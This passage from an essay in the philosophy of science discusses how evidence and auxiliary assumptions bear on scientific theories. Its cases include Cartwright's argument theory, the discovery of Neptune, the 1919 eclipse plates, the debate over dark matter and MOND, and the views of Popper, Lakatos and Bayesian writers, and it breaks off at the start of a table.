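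Later calculations show that a change of method can turn the same kink from evidence against the same phonon hypothesis into evidence for it. Giustino, Cohen and Louie (2007), in *Electron-phonon mechanism does not explain the photoemission kink in cuprate superconductors*, calculated that phonons would produce an effect almost ten times too small. Li, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Unmasking the Origin of Kinks in the Photoemission Spectra of Cuprate Superconductors*, used a method that includes how interactions among the electrons strengthen the effect of phonons, and found that phonons explain the size of the kink. Steven Louie co-wrote both papers. Even if phonons do cause the kink, physicists need a further premise to conclude that phonons bind the electrons into pairs.

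### The argument theory of evidence

Cartwright (2013), in *Evidence, Argument and Prediction*, turns the claim into a definition, which she calls the argument theory. A well-established fact *e* is evidence for a hypothesis *h* if *e* is a premise in a good argument for *h*, or in a good argument for one of that argument's premises. A good argument has only true premises, and they entail the conclusion. In *A Question of Nonsense* she adds that *e* must be essential to the argument. Evidence is therefore a relation between a fact, a hypothesis and an argument that connects them.

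One of Cartwright's examples is measuring a particle's charge from the way its path bends. If a particle of mass *m* moves at speed *v* at right angles to a magnetic field B, its path is a circle of radius *r*, and its charge is

q = mv/(Br)

The radius is evidence for the calculated charge only if this formula applies and the figures for *m*, *v* and B are correct. If the field is 10 percent weaker than the physicist thinks, the true charge is about 11 percent larger than the calculated one. The radius is then not evidence for the calculated value, even if the physicist measured it carefully.

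On this definition, a failed prediction is evidence against a hypothesis if the auxiliaries are true. A successful prediction is evidence for the hypothesis only if a further premise holds, such as "nothing else could have produced this result". Lanzara's group tried to establish that premise by ruling out two of their three candidate causes.

Cartwright compares an argument to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Cartwright and Stegenga, writing about evidence for policy, consider an argument with nine well-grounded premises and one weak one. A long argument like this can be shakier than any of its premises. If each of the nine has a 95 percent chance of being true, the tenth has a 50 percent chance, and these chances are independent, the probability that all ten are true is about 32 percent. Even if all ten had a 95 percent chance, the probability would be only about 60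 percent.

One odd consequence of the definition is that there can never be evidence for a false claim. If the phonon and magnetic explanations exclude each other, at most one camp had evidence for its view. Cartwright accepts this and points out that someone falsely accused of murder may well say, "you couldn't have evidence for that". But people also speak of misleading evidence, such as planted fingerprints. Cartwright would have to say that the fingerprints only seemed to be evidence, because they fitted a plausible argument with a false premise.

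Another consequence of the definition resembles the trick that Grünbaum found in Quine's thesis. Let *e* be the fact that Paris is in France, and let *h* be any true claim. The statement "if Paris is in France, then *h*" is then also true, and it entails *h* together with *e* but not without it. By the definition, then, every fact is evidence for every true claim. Cartwright admits that some facts count as evidence without being useful, and she limits the problem with a slogan: "It's not evidence till there's evidence it's evidence." Nobody has grounds for believing this "if … then" statement without already knowing *h*. But then the demand for separate grounds, rather than the definition itself, rules out the useless cases.

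Two philosophers object that the theory gives too little guidance. Julian Reiss argues that it is not a theory of evidence "for us", because people seldom know whether all of an argument's premises are true. Sherrilyn Roush asks how confident people should be when they have only part of an argument. On her own theory, good evidence makes a hypothesis probable and is more likely to occur if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

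Cartwright replies that there is no degree of confidence that people are rationally entitled to have. They can look for further evidence for the doubtful premises, but eventually they have to stop and decide, or "plump", as she puts it. Whether they decide well depends partly on what would happen if they were wrong. This describes many decisions fairly, but it does not fully answer Roush, because Cartwright also advises policymakers to hedge their bets, and it is hard to know how much to hedge without some idea of how likely the hypothesis is.

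### Longino and Norton

Cartwright cites Helen Longino and John Norton as reaching the same conclusion about background assumptions, but they develop it differently. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), Longino discusses chipped stones that early humans left. Researchers who assumed that hunting by men drove human evolution took the stones to be hunting tools, while those who gave the leading role to women gathering food took them to be tools for digging up and preparing plants. Longino worries that such assumptions can carry social values that nobody in a group notices. She proposes open criticism from people who do not share them.

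Norton's *A Material Theory of Induction* (2003) is about inferences from some cases to all. "Some samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C, so all samples do" is a good inference, but "Some samples of wax melt at 91 °C, so all samples do" is a bad one, although it has the same form. The difference is that bismuth is a chemical element, and samples of an element generally share a melting point, whereas "wax" covers many different mixtures. Norton argues that facts like these, rather than universal rules, justify inductive inferences.

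Cartwright would add "all samples of bismuth melt at the same temperature" as a premise, which makes the inference deductive. Norton leaves it inductive, because the word "generally" in his premise allows exceptions. The risk of error is the same either way, but Cartwright's version shows more clearly which assumption the inference relies on.

### From "it worked there" to "it will work here"

Cartwright developed the argument theory mainly to criticise how governments use randomised controlled trials. In such a trial, researchers assign people at random to a group that gets a treatment or a control group that does not, then compare the groups' average results. Random assignment prevents systematic differences between the groups, though they can still differ by chance in any one trial.

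Cartwright writes the outcome y for person *i* as

y(i) = a + b(i)x(i) + z(i)

Here x is 1 for people who get the treatment and 0 for the others, b(i) is the effect of the treatment on person i, z(i) covers all the other causes, and *a* is a constant. In an ideal trial the average of z is the same in both groups, so subtracting the untreated group's average outcome from the treated group's leaves the average of b. If this is positive, the treatment must have helped at least one person. If it is zero, the treatment may have had no effect, or it may have helped some people and harmed others.

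The effect b(i) differs between people because treatments seldom work alone. A match lights only if there is oxygen, and Cartwright calls such requirements support factors. A reading programme might add 10 points to the scores of children who practise at home and nothing to the scores of other children. If 60 percent of the children in a trial practise at home, the average gain is 6 points. In a school where only 5 percent do, it is half a point, even though the programme works in the same way in both places.

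To predict that a treatment will help some people in a new place, Cartwright thinks we need at least these premises:

- The treatment can contribute to the outcome there, in the trial.
- If it can do so there, it can do so here.
- The support factors it needs are present for at least some people here.

The trial supports only the first. For the others, people need theory and local knowledge. Cartwright (2006), in *Well-Ordered Science*, borrows an example from Jerry Ravetz in which trials show that a fertiliser is safe and effective. Farmers in a distant country then spread it on steep slopes just before heavy rain, at ten or more times the tested dose. It poisons the river and does not help the crops.

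Trials in many different places would help, but Cartwright doubts that they are enough. We can learn the charge of every electron from one good measurement because all electrons have the same charge. Many effects of social programmes depend on complicated local circumstances, so a list of places where a programme worked is weaker evidence that it will work elsewhere. A trial in the place where the programme will be used is better, but its participants may differ from the people who get the programme later, and circumstances may have changed by then.

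In *The Tangle of Science*, Cartwright, Hardie and colleagues (2022) discuss a nutrition programme that taught mothers how to feed their young children better. It appeared to succeed in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but a similar programme in Bangladesh had disappointing results. In rural Bangladesh, mothers often did not control what their children ate. Men usually did the shopping, and where a couple lived with the husband's parents, his mother tended to run the kitchen. The programmes also gave out extra food, which helps a child only if the family does not cut back on other meals.

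The Tamil Nadu programme was a public project, not a randomised trial, so even the claim that it worked there needed extra assumptions. But a perfect trial in Tamil Nadu would not have prevented the mistake, because its result would have fitted "educating mothers improves children's nutrition" and "educating whoever controls the food improves children's nutrition" equally well. Choosing which to rely on in Bangladesh required knowledge of families there.

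One practical method is to write down every step by which a programme is supposed to work and ask what could go wrong at each. *The Tangle of Science* does this for a phone app meant to improve nutrition in Indonesia. People might not trust the app's advice, for example, or might have no health worker nearby when it tells them to see one. Cartwright is still working on the problem, in working papers from 2025 and 2026 called *Can I Make This Policy Work Here?* The later paper uses a South African HIV/AIDS policy as its example.

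### The Tangle of Science

*The Tangle of Science* extends the argument from evidence to everything scientists produce, including instruments, measures, models, methods and data sets. Most of these are neither true nor false, so Cartwright and colleagues ask whether they are reliable for a particular purpose. The American consumer price index, for instance, may be a good guide to average prices but a poor one for setting veterans' benefits. Cartwright reports Reiss's explanation that many veterans cannot easily get to the large suburban shops whose low prices bring the average down.

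The "tangle" is the network of work that makes a product reliable. In *Why Trust Science?*, Cartwright discusses an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will be arrested again. Its defenders cited the training of the officers who enter the data, and checks that different officers score the same person alike. She says this work neither directly confirms the algorithm's predictions nor supplies background assumptions for deriving them. The second claim is debatable, because "officers enter the data consistently" looks like an ordinary auxiliary. The idea of a tangle may add little to the logic of Duhem's problem, but it explains more fully how scientists come to trust their auxiliaries.

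A set of beliefs can be coherent and still false, so Cartwright and colleagues need to explain how a tangle differs from Quine's web of belief, or from any set of ideas that fit together. They answer that a good tangle meets three conditions: it contains many different kinds of product, these bear on one another and on the purpose in hand, and they also belong to tangles in distant fields. The last condition is the most useful reply, because a thermometer that works in chemistry, medicine and baking has passed tests that have nothing to do with the theory it is now helping to test. But Cartwright and colleagues do not say how fully a tangle must meet each condition, and they accept that even a good tangle can fail. Their book also has serious omissions for a work about why science is reliable. It leaves out the many published findings that other researchers have been unable to replicate,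 and it says little about the career incentives that encourage unreliable work.

Its most persuasive examples are those in which part of the tangle is missing. In 1963 a landslide fell into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in the Italian Alps. The dam held, but the water that poured over it destroyed a town. As Cartwright tells it, the chief engineer had relied on the general principle that limestone "is honest because it reveals its flaws on its surface". The engineers thought a detailed geological study unnecessary, although local people knew of large limestone landslides further up the valley. They also concentrated on whether the dam would stand, and seem to have assumed that people would be safe if it did.

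Cartwright (2024), in *Reliability Trumps Truth*, adds that scientific claims need something like product labels. Physicists know not to use Newton's mechanics for speeds close to that of light, even if nobody writes this down each time. Other claims lose their labels when people repeat them. Her colleague Adrian Simpson complains that a report on a trial of a reading programme called Abracadabra credited the gains to the programme alone. The trial had measured the difference between Abracadabra and whatever the control group was using, so a school that already teaches reading well should expect a smaller gain.

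How much to put on the label is a matter of judgement. In the original trials of the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19, people received two doses about three to four weeks apart. Researchers could truthfully have reported that the vaccines worked with doses "three to four weeks apart" or "at least three to four weeks apart", but the second wording suggests that a longer gap might work too. Britain and Canada lengthened the gap in 2021, while American regulators refused to, citing a lack of evidence. Cartwright does not say which wording was better, because that depends on background knowledge about vaccines that she does not have.

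## How auxiliary assumptions take the blame, and when that is fair

When a prediction fails, scientists usually keep a theory that has served them well and blame something else, such as an unseen object or a faulty instrument. Sometimes they are right, but people can defend a bad theory in the same way, so philosophers have looked for rules that separate a fair repair from an excuse. The history of theories of gravity is a good test of such rules because the repairs came with exact numbers and some of the repairs were wrong.

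### Neptune and Vulcan

After William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, astronomers realised that earlier observers had recorded it 17 times and taken it for a star. No orbit fitted both these old positions and the new ones, even after Alexis Bouvard allowed for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. As Krajnović (2016) recounts in *The contrivance of Neptune*, the gap between the predicted and observed positions shrank in the 1820s, almost disappeared around 1830 and was larger than ever by the 1840s.

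Astronomers suspected most of their auxiliary assumptions in turn. Bouvard blamed the old observations of Uranus, but new ones soon disagreed with his tables too. A single comet strike around 1781 could not explain errors that kept changing, and neither a heavy moon nor a thin medium slowing the planet fit the observations. That left an unseen planet, or a law of gravity that was wrong so far from the Sun.

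The German astronomer Friedrich Wilhelm Bessel tried changing the law of gravity. He supposed that gravity pulls more strongly on some materials than on others, but he could not explain Uranus's motion this way. Some years later he tested the idea on materials including iron and stone from meteorites. According to *That Star Is Not on the Map* (2021), he found that gravity acts equally on all of them to within 6 parts in 10,000. By 1840 Bessel was telling a public audience that astronomers would find a new planet.

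The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier never doubted Newton's law. He used the errors in Uranus's predicted position to work out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause them. In June 1846 he predicted its position to within about 10 degrees, and his final prediction was a longitude of 325°58′. Johann Galle, at the Berlin Observatory, received a letter from Le Verrier on 23 September and searched that night with a student, Heinrich d'Arrest. They found a star that was missing from a new chart of the area, and by the next night it had moved. It was Neptune, at a longitude of 326°57′, which is 59 arcminutes, or about one degree, from the prediction. Gillies gives the gap as 52 arcminutes.

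Le Verrier had relied on a false auxiliary assumption. He needed a distance for the planet to start his calculation, and he took it from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the distances of the known planets. The rule put the new planet 38 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, but Neptune is only 30 times as far. The prediction still worked because the timing of the errors in Uranus's motion indicated the planet's direction fairly well, even with the wrong distance.

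Le Verrier also tried to explain a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, moves round the Sun about 43 arcseconds a century further than the pull of the other planets can explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). In 1859 Le Verrier blamed unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit, and astronomers began to look for a planet there, which they called Vulcan. Several people reported seeing it, including a French country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, but nobody could confirm the sightings. Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced that he had detected a second planet, according to *The History of Astrometry* (2012).

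In 1915 Einstein explained the drift by replacing Newton's law. In his general theory of relativity, the perihelion advances on each orbit by an angle (in radians) of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and *a* and *e* describe the size and shape of Mercury's orbit. This comes to 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. The American astronomer Simon Newcomb had measured the unexplained drift as 41.24 ± 2.09 arcseconds in 1898. Einstein had no number in the formula that he could adjust to fit.

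The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these two cases to argue that Duhem's appeal to good sense helps very little. The same astronomer defended the same law in the same way both times, but he was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury.

### The plates that favoured Newton

Einstein's theory also predicted that the Sun bends light. A star seen right beside the Sun's edge should appear 1.75 arcseconds farther from the Sun than usual. The shift should be 0.87 arcseconds if light falls like other matter under Newton's law, and zero if gravity does not affect light. Einstein himself had calculated the half value in 1911, and it became known as the "Newtonian" value. Physics Today's *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse* points out that the German astronomer Johann Georg von Soldner had published a similar figure in 1804, using only Newton's physics.

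Astronomers at the time could photograph stars near the Sun only during a total eclipse. For the eclipse of 29 May 1919, one British team took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil. Arthur Eddington led another team, with one telescope, to the island of Principe, off West Africa. Dyson, Eddington and Davidson (1920) reported the results in *A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field*. In 1979 astronomers at the Royal Greenwich Observatory published new measurements of the photographic plates from Sobral. The margins in the table are standard deviations.

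| Telescope | Result in 1919 | Remeasured in 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98″ ± 0.18″ | 1.90″ ± 0.11″ |
| Principe, astrographic | 1.61″ ± 0.45″ | plates lost |
| Sobral, astrographic | 0.93″, no margin given | 1.55″ ± 0.34″ |

The Sobral astrographic telescope, a type built to photograph wide fields of stars, gave almost exactly the Newtonian value. Dyson and colleagues gave its plates little weight because the images were blurred. The telescope had been in focus two nights before the eclipse and was in focus again in July, though nobody had adjusted it. They blamed the Sun's heat, which had probably distorted the mirror that fed light into the telescope. The observers at Sobral had already noted on 30 May, before anyone had measured a star's position, that it was "doubtful whether much can be got from these plates".

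Losing focus can also change the scale of a photograph. If the whole picture is slightly enlarged, the stars seem to have moved outwards, as they do when the Sun bends their light. Enlargement moves the outermost stars most, whereas gravity moves the innermost stars most, but this difference is hard to measure on blurred images of a few stars. On average, the plates gave

α + 0.243e = 0.0435

where α is the shift due to gravity at a standard distance from the Sun, and *e* is the change of scale. Both are in turns of the measuring screw. The plates themselves suggested that *e* was 0.082. This makes α about 0.024, which corresponds to 0.93 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. But if the scale had changed only as much as the atmosphere and the Earth's motion would make it change, *e* would be 0.020 and the shift would be 1.52 arcseconds. So the Newtonian result itself depended on an auxiliary assumption,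 that the telescope's scale had changed a good deal during the eclipse.

In *Human Frailty*, a chapter of *The Knowledge Machine* (2020), the philosopher Michael Strevens objects that the astronomers could explain the blurring but gave no reason why it should produce the Newtonian value. He quotes the American astronomer W. W. Campbell, who wrote in 1923 that "the logic of the situation does not seem entirely clear". The equation partly answers this objection by showing how a mistake about the scale would lower the result, but the astronomers of 1919 could not show that they had made such a mistake.

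In 1980, the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour accused Eddington of bias. They argued that the rejected Sobral plates were about as good as the Principe plates he kept. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, reply that this comparison was a mistake. Earman and Glymour used only the scatter among the plates for Sobral, but the whole uncertainty for Principe, including an allowance for faults that affect every plate alike.

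Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, finds that Frank Dyson, not Eddington, made the decision. Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, was in charge of the Sobral plates and had been sceptical about relativity. In an early draft he averaged the results of the two Sobral telescopes, which gave a figure very close to Einstein's value. Eddington objected because the two results plainly disagreed.

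Leaving the plates out made little difference to the outcome. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) reports an uncertainty of 0.50 arcseconds for the 0.93 figure. Weighting all three 1919 results by their precision gives an average of 1.83 ± 0.16 arcseconds, which is six standard deviations from the Newtonian value and half a standard deviation from Einstein's. This calculation is rough because it treats a distorted mirror as if it caused only random scatter.

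The astronomers had good reason to blame the mirror, because they had seen the fault before they knew which theory it would count against. New measurements in the 1970s support them. The Greenwich team had measured the plates in only one direction in 1919, and measuring both directions made it easier to separate the change of scale from the bending of light. The new value is still imprecise, but it is much closer to Einstein's prediction than to the Newtonian one.

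Dyson and colleagues also considered whether gas around the Sun had refracted the light, which would have counted against Einstein. They calculated that, to explain the deflection, gas even one solar radius above the surface would have to bend light as strongly as air at about 1/140 of normal pressure. The Sun has no gas that dense so far out.

### Unseen matter or a different law

Astronomers face a similar choice today over the motions of galaxies. A body on a circular orbit well outside most of the mass M that attracts it should move at a speed of

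v = √(GM/r)

where r is its distance from the centre. Neptune, 30 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, moves at 5.4 kilometres per second, against the Earth's 29.8. The outer parts of a galaxy should likewise move more slowly than the parts closer in. But when Vera Rubin and her colleagues measured 21 spiral galaxies, they found no such drop. The speeds stayed roughly constant as far out as they could measure. Reynolds (2018), in *The Duhem-Quine thesis and the dark matter problem*, recommends the case for teaching physics students about Duhem.

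Suppose a galaxy's visible matter has the mass of 100 billion Suns. Newton's laws predict an orbital speed of 120 kilometres per second about 100,000 light-years from the centre, and 85 at twice that distance. If the measured speed is 200 at both distances, the galaxy must contain 2.8 times its visible mass within the smaller distance and 5.6 times within the larger. Astronomers call the extra mass dark matter.

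The Israeli physicist Mordehai Milgrom proposed in 1983 that the law is wrong instead. On his view, known as modified Newtonian dynamics or MOND, Newton's laws fail when accelerations are much smaller than a constant a₀, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. The true acceleration is then √(a₀g), where *g* is the one that Newton's law gives. For a circular orbit this means that

v²/r = √(a₀GM/r²), so v⁴ = GMa₀

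The distance r cancels out, so the speed is the same at every large distance. For the galaxy in the example, it is 200 kilometres per second without any dark matter.

Some changes to the law fail. Reynolds considers adding a force that weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. This also keeps the speeds constant, but it makes v² proportional to the galaxy's mass, so a galaxy with four times the mass should rotate twice as fast. Observed galaxies rotate only about 1.4 times as fast, as Milgrom's formula implies.

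MOND does best with single galaxies. It predicts their rotation from the visible matter alone, and it correctly predicted the speeds of very faint galaxies that astronomers had hardly studied in 1983. It does worse with galaxy clusters, where even its supporters have to assume about twice as much matter as astronomers can see. In the Bullet Cluster, two clusters have passed through each other and left much of their hot gas behind in the middle. The gas makes up most of the visible matter, yet the bending of light from more distant galaxies shows that most of the mass is elsewhere. Dark matter also explains the pattern of faint ripples in the radiation left over from the early universe, which is hard to explain with a new law of gravity alone.

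By the end of 2025, nobody had identified what dark matter is. In 2025 LUX-ZEPLIN, an experiment in South Dakota that watches ten tonnes of liquid xenon for collisions with dark matter particles, published results from 280 days of observation and found none. In December the team announced a search for lighter particles, based on 417 days of data, which found signs of neutrinos from the Sun but no dark matter. These results rule out some kinds of particle but leave many others possible.

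Astronomers have also tested MOND on pairs of stars that orbit each other so far apart that their accelerations fall below a₀. Kyu-Hyun Chae reported in 2023 that gravity between such stars is about 40 percent stronger than Newton's law predicts. Indranil Banik and colleagues studied 8,611 pairs and concluded in 2024 that Newton's law fits far better than MOND. Much of the disagreement concerns a familiar auxiliary assumption about unseen companions. An undetected object orbiting close to one of the two stars makes that star move faster, which looks like stronger gravity. Chae continued to report an anomaly in 2025, using smaller samples with more accurate velocities.

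On the whole the evidence favours dark matter, because dark matter helps explain observations of clusters and the early universe as well as galaxies. But if most of a galaxy's matter is invisible, it remains odd that a simple formula can predict the galaxy's rotation from its visible matter.

### Popper's rule

Popper advised physicists to guess which assumption is wrong, "perhaps helped by independent tests of some portions of the system" (quoted by Reynolds). But in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) he proposed that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes the whole system more testable. This rule excludes ad hoc changes, which remove a failed prediction and lead to no new ones.

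Popper's own example of an ad hoc change shows how hard it can be to recognise one. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects contract slightly in the direction of their motion, by just enough to hide the effect. Popper thought this had no further testable consequences, but Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that it did. If the contraction were the only change, an instrument with arms of unequal length should still detect the Earth's motion as the Earth's speed varied. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had done that experiment in 1932 and detected nothing, so the contraction hypothesis was testable and, by itself, failed the test.

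Neptune easily passes Popper's test, because Le Verrier's change implied that anyone with a good telescope would find a planet in a small patch of sky. Vulcan passes too, because a planet inside Mercury's orbit should sometimes cross the Sun's face as a dark spot and be visible beside the Sun during a total eclipse. That seems right for 1859, when it was sensible to look for Vulcan. The rule is more useful for judging what people said after failing to find it. Someone who then blamed matter too fine to see was withdrawing the failed prediction and needed to make a new one. The German astronomer Hugo von Seeliger did so in 1906, when he blamed clouds of dust that would also explain the zodiacal light, a faint glow along the path of the planets.

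Changes to the law can be ad hoc as well. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall noted that Mercury's drift would follow if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 rather than 2. He chose the exponent to fit Mercury, but his law was still testable, because it implied that the Moon's closest point to the Earth would drift about 140 arcseconds a century more than under Newton's law. Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled this out by 1903.

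Popper's rule is harder to apply to the eclipse plates. Setting a result aside makes a theory less testable at first, because it removes a chance for the theory to fail. But the explanation for the bad plates could also be tested. If the Sun's heat had spoiled the focus, the telescope should work properly at night, and it did. Astronomers with better photographs should also find the full shift at later eclipses. Campbell and Robert Trümpler observed the next suitable eclipse from Australia in 1922, and their result supported Einstein.

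The bare claim that there is unseen matter barely passes the test. For nearly any speeds v that astronomers measure in a galaxy, they can make Newton's laws fit by assuming a mass of v²r/G within each distance r. The wind on Cartwright's banknote raised the same problem. Dark matter becomes properly testable when physicists add that the same mass must bend light, or that it consists of a particular kind of particle. MOND is more testable for single galaxies, since one value of a₀ has to fit them all. It loses some of this advantage when its supporters assume unseen matter in clusters.

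### Lakatos's research programmes

Imre Lakatos thought Popper was wrong to judge changes one at a time. He set out his alternative in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). A research programme has a hard core, which its supporters agree not to give up, and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when predictions fail. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravity, and the belt included the assumed number of planets.

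Lakatos illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from its predicted path. A Newtonian astronomer blames an unknown planet. When nobody can see it, he says that it is too small for existing telescopes and asks for a bigger one. When that fails, he says that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, and scientists send a satellite to look for the cloud. If they don't detect one, he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments. Nobody treats Newton's law as refuted at any point. But if any of the searches had succeeded, people would have celebrated it as a triumph for Newton.

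Because scientists are not forced to give up the core of a research programme, Lakatos judged a programme by its whole series of changes to the auxiliary assumptions. The series is progressive if the changes predict new facts and scientists confirm some of these predictions. It is degenerating if the changes only explain facts that others have already discovered. He thought scientists should prefer a progressive programme to a degenerating rival. The psychologist Paul Meehl later used this standard to criticise theories in his field.

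By this standard Neptune was a great success for Newton's programme. The Vulcan hypothesis also predicted a new fact, but nobody confirmed it. This single failure did not make the programme degenerate while it was doing well elsewhere. Einstein's programme then explained the drift in Mercury's orbit and predicted the bending of light.

Astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years, so it is not obvious that it counts as a new fact. Elie Zahar, a colleague of Lakatos, proposed in 1973 that a fact can count as new if scientists did not use it to construct the theory. Einstein did not build the 43 arcseconds into his equations, although he had long hoped to explain them. He therefore gets credit for explaining Mercury's drift under Zahar's definition, but Hall does not, because he chose his exponent to fit it.

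Lakatos's standard helps less with the eclipse plates. Blaming the mirror was not part of a series of changes that protected relativity, and relativity was too new in 1919 to have much of a record. A defender of Newton could equally have blamed the 4-inch telescope, but it showed no evidence of a serious fault. The astronomers had to examine the instruments to decide which telescope to trust, and the records of the competing theories would not have helped much.

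Dark matter and MOND both have mixed records of prediction. Supporters of dark matter predicted much of the pattern in the cosmic microwave background before astronomers had measured it in detail. But they explained many regularities in the rotation of galaxies only afterwards, by adding details about how stars and gas affect dark matter. MOND's supporters predicted some of those regularities in advance, but had to account for galaxy clusters afterwards. Which programme is more progressive depends on how much weight each success deserves, and Lakatos gave no way to calculate those weights.

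### Telling Neptune from Vulcan in advance

Astronomers in 1859 could not have used Popper's rule or Lakatos's to tell that Neptune was real and Vulcan was not. Both proposed planets led to new predictions, which is all that Popper required. Lakatos also asked whether any of the predictions had been confirmed, which astronomers could find out only by looking. If anything, the success with Neptune gave them reason to expect that they would find Vulcan too.

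An astronomer at the time could have noticed some differences between the two cases, however. The errors in Uranus's position rose and fell over many decades, and Le Verrier could use their timing to work out where Neptune was. Mercury's extra drift was steady, so in effect it gave him a single number. A heavier planet close to the Sun, a lighter one further out or a ring of small bodies could all have produced that drift, and he couldn't work out the position of any of them from it. The prediction of Vulcan was therefore vaguer and, in Popper's terms, less testable.

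Earlier observations also fit Vulcan less well than Neptune. Nobody had reason to notice Neptune before 1846, because it is too faint to see without a telescope and looks like a star through a small one. A planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury should have been fairly bright, and people had watched the area around the Sun during many eclipses without finding one. Le Verrier saw this problem and at first preferred a ring of small bodies to a single planet.

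These differences justified more confidence in Neptune than in Vulcan, but not certainty about either. A vague hypothesis can be true, and astronomers can overlook a planet. Le Verrier was wrong about Vulcan, but it was reasonable for him to propose it. If only correct repairs counted as fair, nobody could know whether a repair was fair until the question was settled, so a rule for judging fairness couldn't help scientists decide what to try.

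### Feyerabend's objection

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend argued in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970) and *Against Method* (1975) that Lakatos's standard can't settle when scientists should abandon a degenerating programme, because such a programme can recover. If scientists may wait for a recovery, they can always wait a little longer, so the standard never requires them to stop. With a time limit, they would sometimes give up just before a success.

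One of Lakatos's own examples supports Feyerabend. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. Prout's supporters blamed impurities, with little success for most of the century. In the twentieth century, physicists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, about three quarters with a weight close to 35 and a quarter close to 37. Prout's idea was nearly right, but chemists had tested it using a mistaken assumption about what a pure element was.

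Lakatos replied that he had never meant to tell scientists when to stop. They may work on a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record and the risk they are taking, but journals may refuse their papers and funding bodies may refuse them money. Feyerabend took this as an admission that the standard does not guide scientists' choices, since they can follow it whatever they choose to do. He also argued that if funding bodies use it to cut off support, they may prevent the recovery that would have changed the verdict on the programme.

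A research programme's progress depends partly on its resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Lakatos and Feyerabend each suggested that a programme's success owes much to the talent, determination and resources of its supporters. Far more physicists work on dark matter than on MOND, so we should expect them to make more discoveries even if both ideas were equally promising.

Lakatos's standard can be used to judge how a programme is doing now, though Feyerabend was right that it cannot determine when a scientist should give up. By 1900 astronomers had looked for Vulcan for four decades without a confirmed sighting, and they could see that this was a poor record without knowing Einstein's later theory. They had good reason to doubt that Vulcan existed, but could still reasonably have looked for it at the next eclipse.

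Neither Popper nor Lakatos said how much each failed search should have lowered an astronomer's confidence. That depends on how likely the search was to succeed if the planet existed. James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, searched for Neptune in the summer of 1846 and, according to Krajnović, observed it three times without recognising it. A failed search like his is only weak evidence that there is no planet, and we need probabilities to say how weak.

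## Dividing the blame by probability

Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability named after the eighteenth-century minister Thomas Bayes, gives a way to work out how far a failed search like Challis's should lower an astronomer's confidence. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior probability of the hypothesis, and P(H | E), read "the probability of H given E", is its posterior probability. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence:

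P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)

Suppose that an astronomer in 1846 gave the new planet a probability of 0.8 and thought that a hurried search had a 30 percent chance of finding it if it existed. If the search failed, the probability should drop to

(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.74

If the search had been thorough, with a 95 percent chance of success, the same failure should have lowered the probability to 0.17.

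Bayesians think that people should revise their beliefs by Bayes' theorem. To apply it to Duhem's problem, they list the four possible combinations of a hypothesis H and an auxiliary assumption A: both true, only H true, only A true, and neither true. They multiply the prior probability of each combination by the probability of the observed result in that case, then divide each product by the sum of all four. If H and A together rule out the result, the first combination ends up with probability zero, and the other three share the probability in proportion to their products.

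### The Moon's unexplained acceleration

The philosopher Jon Dorling published the standard example in 1979. *The Duhem Problem* (2018) traces the example to two issues that arose from Lakatos's work. In *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982), Dorling repeated the calculation and worked out which inputs mattered.

Ancient records of eclipses suggest that the Moon has been speeding up very slowly. After T centuries it is about 10T² arcseconds ahead of where it would be at a constant speed, which is more than a degree after 2,000 years. In 1787 Laplace used Newton's theory to explain this. The Earth's orbit is becoming more nearly circular, which slightly weakens the Sun's average disturbance of the Moon and lets the Moon move faster. His figure matched the observations, and astronomers counted it as a triumph for Newton's theory.

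In 1853 the English mathematician John Couch Adams showed, in *On the Secular Variation of the Moon's Mean Motion*, that Laplace's calculation was incomplete. The corrected theory eventually accounted for only about 6 of the 10 arcseconds. The observation that had confirmed Newton's theory now conflicted with it, but few astronomers doubted the theory as a result. Instead, they came to accept that the Earth's rotation is slowing down. Astronomers who timed the Moon by the Earth's rotation were using a clock that ran slow, so the Moon seemed to speed up.

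In the calculation, H is Newton's theory, and A is the assumption that nothing, including tidal friction, winds and the formation of mountains, affects the Earth's rotation enough to matter. Dorling gave H a prior probability of 0.9 and A a prior probability of 0.6. He treated them as independent, so the prior probability that both are true is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

| Newton's theory (H) | Steady rotation (A) | Prior | Probability of the result | Product |
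|---|---|---|---|---|
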